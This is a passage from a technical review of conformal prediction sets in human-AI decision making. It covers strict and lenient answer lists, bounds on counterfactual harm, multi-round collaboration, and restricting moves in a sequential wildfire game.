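That count isn't quite the right comparison, because people in the strict version also make mistakes when the list contains the true label. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 lists lack the label, and that people in the strict version get 850 of the other 900 right. People in the lenient version get 40 of the 100 right and 820 of the 900. They make 80 errors on lists that contain the label, twice the number they get right on lists that lack it, but their total of 860 correct answers still beats the strict version's 850. They would fall behind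 only if they got fewer than 810 of the 900 right. The success rates are better evidence. Since the strict version did better, letting people leave the list must have lost more correct answers than it gained.

This result depends on how often the lists leave out the right answer and how easily people notice. If a classifier regularly missed something obvious to people, they would have more chances to correct it, and the lenient version might then do better.

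### A trial with free choice

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial and registered its main comparisons in advance. Each participant did one of three tasks: naming objects photographed from awkward angles (ObjectNet), naming the emotion in a Reddit comment (GoEmotions), or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to (Few-NERD). For each task, one group of 50 people had no help, another saw the model's top three labels, and a third saw conformal lists of varying length. The two kinds of list contained the true label about equally often, and participants knew this rate.

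People with conformal lists were more accurate than people with three-label lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. They were also more accurate than people without help. Speed showed no consistent pattern.

| Task | Model alone | Conformal lists with the true label | Average length | Answers chosen from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 95% |
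| GoEmotions | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 92% |
| Few-NERD | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 99% |

This is good evidence for lists that vary in length. It doesn't test the strict rule, because everyone was allowed to answer outside the list. They rarely did, so a strict rule could have directly changed at most 8% of the answers on any task.

The trial is less encouraging about complementarity, where a person using the system does better than either the person or the AI alone. People with lists beat the model only on ObjectNet. On GoEmotions they reached 59.1% accuracy, eight points below the model, although the list contained the right answer 91.8% of the time. Most of their errors therefore came from picking a wrong label when the right one was on the list. They would have done better by always picking the label the model ranked first, but the lists did not show which one that was.

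Tuning could prevent this failure. If the list always keeps the classifier's top label, the shortest setting reproduces the classifier's answers and the longest leaves the expert to decide alone, so the best setting is at least as accurate as either. On GoEmotions, a tuned strict system could therefore have reached at least 67.2%, though possibly by showing one label every time and leaving the expert nothing to decide.

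Hullman and colleagues argue that when a person has no relevant information that the model lacks, automation should give the best decisions. The case for keeping an expert is stronger when she has information of her own, such as what a patient told her. But a strict list can stop her from using it if the information points to a label that isn't on the list.

They also object to judging decisions by their accuracy. A doctor may correctly judge that a patient's skin condition is most likely melanoma and later learn that it was psoriasis. Scoring her answer against the outcome counts a sound judgement as a mistake. Accuracy also gives all errors the same weight, whereas missing a melanoma is much worse than testing for one that isn't there. These problems matter little when people label photographs of bears and ovens, but in medicine a strict list tuned for accuracy might drop a rare but deadly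 condition because it is unlikely, even though the doctor ought to test for it.

### When the system makes a correct expert wrong

Average accuracy also hides losses when they are outweighed by gains. Suppose an expert is right in 76 of 100 cases alone and in 86 with the system. The system may have corrected ten errors and caused none, or it may have corrected 15 and caused five new ones. The strict rule can cause new errors when the prediction set leaves out the true label.

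In their 2024 paper with Suhas Thejaswi, Straitouri and colleagues call this counterfactual harm and set out to limit it. Their measure is the share of all cases in which the expert is right alone but would have been wrong with the system. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the assumption that removing wrong labels never spoils a correct answer, it has a simple form:

harm = share of cases where the expert is right alone and the list lacks the true label

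Under the assumption, the system does no harm when its list contains the correct label. The designer can therefore estimate the harm from labelled cases and experts' unaided answers alone, before anyone uses the system.

She can also cap the average harm by choosing a harm bound, the largest average she will accept. The paper calls this bound α, but it is separate from the α that sets the length of the lists. For each possible threshold, she goes through n cases with unaided answers and counts the k cases in which the expert was right but the list would have lacked the correct label. The threshold is acceptable if (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than the harm bound. With 120 cases, a bound of 0.05 allows up to five such cases and a bound of 0.01 allows none. Longer lists never raise k, so if one threshold is acceptable, every threshold that gives longer lists is too.

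If the designer assumes only interventional monotonicity, the weaker claim about success rates, she can no longer calculate the harm exactly. The formula above gives only a lower limit, because shorter lists might turn some correct answers into wrong ones even when they contain the true label. Suppose that six of ten experts are right alone and the list contains the label. Under the weaker assumption, at least six are right with the list. Up to four may be wrong, and all four could have been right alone. The harm beyond that lower limit is therefore at most the share of cases in which the expert is wrong alone and the list contains the label.

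The gap between the two limits is often large, according to the paper, and the human study shows how large. Showing all 16 labels does no harm because it is the same as leaving people alone, yet the upper limit on harm is 24%, their whole error rate. Shorter lists don't solve the problem. The classifier's top label is right in 84.8% of cases, while people alone are right in only 76.0%, so in at least 8.8% of cases a list with just that label contains the correct answer and the person alone is wrong. Longer lists can only increase that share. For this classifier and these people, the weaker assumption therefore can't guarantee any harm bound below 8.8%. The paper's main experiments used bounds of 1% and 5% and assumed counterfactual monotonicity.

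In those experiments, every system that removed any labels caused some harm, and more accurate systems caused more harm. The most accurate systems exceeded a harm bound of 0.01. The trade-off appeared with five classifiers when a logit model supplied the answers, and again with the real answers from the human study. In the second test, accuracy was measured, but harm was calculated from the formula and is only as reliable as the assumption behind that formula.

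The cap applies to the average over all cases, so harm could still fall mostly on one group of patients. The cap also counts all wrong answers as equally bad, a simplification the authors acknowledge.

### People who adapt to the system

All of this assumes that experts keep answering in the same way, but regular use of the system may change how they answer. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*. In their design, the person first proposes a short list of answers and the AI replies with its own. They can go back and forth several times before the person decides, and the person never has to choose from the AI's list.

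The designer sets two targets. One limits how often the AI omits a right answer the person had proposed, and the other limits how often it omits one the person had missed. Once the true answer to each problem is known, the software adjusts the threshold for each target. A failure raises that threshold by a step size η times (1 − target), which makes later lists longer, and a success lowers it by η times the target. After T problems, the average failure rate is at most the target plus (1 + η)/(ηT). With a step size of 0.1 and 1,000 problems, the added term is about one percentage point. This bound holds however the person behaves, even if their habits change along the way.

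Fifty people took part in the test, which used 1,000 problems. A participant saw a cluttered picture for one second and guessed the number of, say, triangles as a range of three whole numbers. An AI working from a noisy copy of the picture then produced a list of numbers, and the participant had a second, shorter look. In one version of the system, people whose range included the right number gave that number up 35.3% of the time when the AI's list omitted it, and 5.1% of the time when the list included it.

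Letting people choose freely therefore does not prevent harm, though requiring them to choose from the list would have forced an error whenever it left out the right number. The AI probably omitted the right number more often on difficult pictures, where people were also less sure, so the omission may not explain the whole difference. Comparing versions of the system is more reliable because the researchers assigned people to them at random. People abandoned more of their correct answers with a version allowed to omit those answers 30% of the time than with one allowed to omit them 5% of the time.

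The guarantee covers the AI's lists, not people's final decisions. Each participant solved only 20 problems, too few to show the effects of months of use. The updating rule is the useful part for the strict system, because it could replace a threshold fixed in advance if the true labels arrive soon enough.

### Lists that a threshold cannot produce

Tuning α finds the best member of one nested family of lists, all of which follow the classifier's ranking. De Toni and colleagues show with three labels that a better list may lie outside this family. For one case, the classifier correctly gives label 1 a probability of 0.40, label 2 a probability of 0.35 and label 3 a probability of 0.25. The expert is bad at recognising label 1: when it is true, she is equally likely to give any of the three answers. When label 2 or label 3 is true, she is right 60% of the time and otherwise answers 1. Their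 logit model then gives these success rates:

| List | If 1 is true | If 2 is true | If 3 is true | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| {1, 2} | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.41 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

The best list, {2, 3}, leaves out the most likely label because the expert confuses that label with all the others. No threshold on the classifier's ranking can produce {2, 3}, so the best nested list is all three labels, with an accuracy of 0.49. But {2, 3} also does more harm, because the expert correctly answers "1" in about 13% of cases when shown all three labels, and would get all of those cases wrong when shown {2, 3}.

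De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best list is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case when there are many labels. Even getting within a fixed factor of the best accuracy is NP-hard, for any factor smaller than the number of labels. With 16 labels, a computer can check all 65,535 possible lists, but it is harder to know how accurate the expert would be with each one.

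Their practical method builds lists one label at a time, each time adding the label that most increases the predicted accuracy. It repeats this for the classifier's top label, its top two, and so on, and keeps the list with the highest predicted accuracy. The lists it considers include every nested list, so the predicted accuracy of its choice is at least as high as that of any nested list. These predictions come from the logit model, which the 2023 paper did not need.

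The gains on the photographs were modest. At the noise level of the human study, predicted accuracy rose from 0.919 to 0.925, and at the highest noise level from 0.860 to 0.874. The simulated experts followed exactly the model that the method used, so real people might gain less or nothing. De Toni and colleagues suggest learning the lists from people's answers instead. That would need many more answers, because monotonicity only links a list to lists that contain it or that it contains, so we can learn little from an answer given with {1, 2} about how people would answer with {2, 3}.

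### From single answers to sequences of decisions

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applies the strict rule to a game in which each choice affects the next. A wildfire spreads across a map of 100 tiles, and at each step the player puts out one burning tile. An AI agent trained on the game rates the possible moves, and the player may choose only from those rated close to the best. A setting called ε, from 0 to 1, determines how close a rating must be. At 1 the player may choose any move, and near 0 usually only the agent's top-rated move remains.

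In the study, which cost £5,280, 1,600 people played 16,000 games. At the best setting, players earned a reward 29.65% higher than people without help and 2.31% higher than the agent playing alone. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, with later losses counting slightly less, so the first figure means roughly 30% fewer tiles lost. Most of that gain came from bringing people up to the agent's level, since the agent was already far better. The 2.31% margin over the agent is the evidence for complementarity. However, the researchers chose the best setting and measured its advantage on the same games, which tends to exaggerate a small margin. They call the task a toy game and question how far the result generalises.

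The earlier kind of counterfactual inference doesn't work here because a different move at one step changes the fire at every later step, so one game can't show how the same player would have done with another setting. The search instead relies on the average reward changing gradually with ε. To ensure this, the software adds a small random bonus to the ratings of all moves except the best, so a slight change in ε only slightly changes the chance of each set of moves. The algorithm divides the range of ε into intervals, tries the midpoint of each one repeatedly, drops the intervals that do clearly worse than the best, and halves the rest. In a simulation using the recorded results, the search came closer to the best setting than an even spread of the same number of games over 100 intervals did.

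As in the 2023 paper, the theory is much looser than the practice. The algorithm needs an upper limit on how steeply the average reward can change with ε. With the experiment's values, the proof gives a limit of about 1.6 million times the largest reward possible in one step, which is too high to be useful. The experiment used a slope of 150. This worked on its data, but a designer with a new task would have to guess the number, and too low a guess could make the search discard the best setting.
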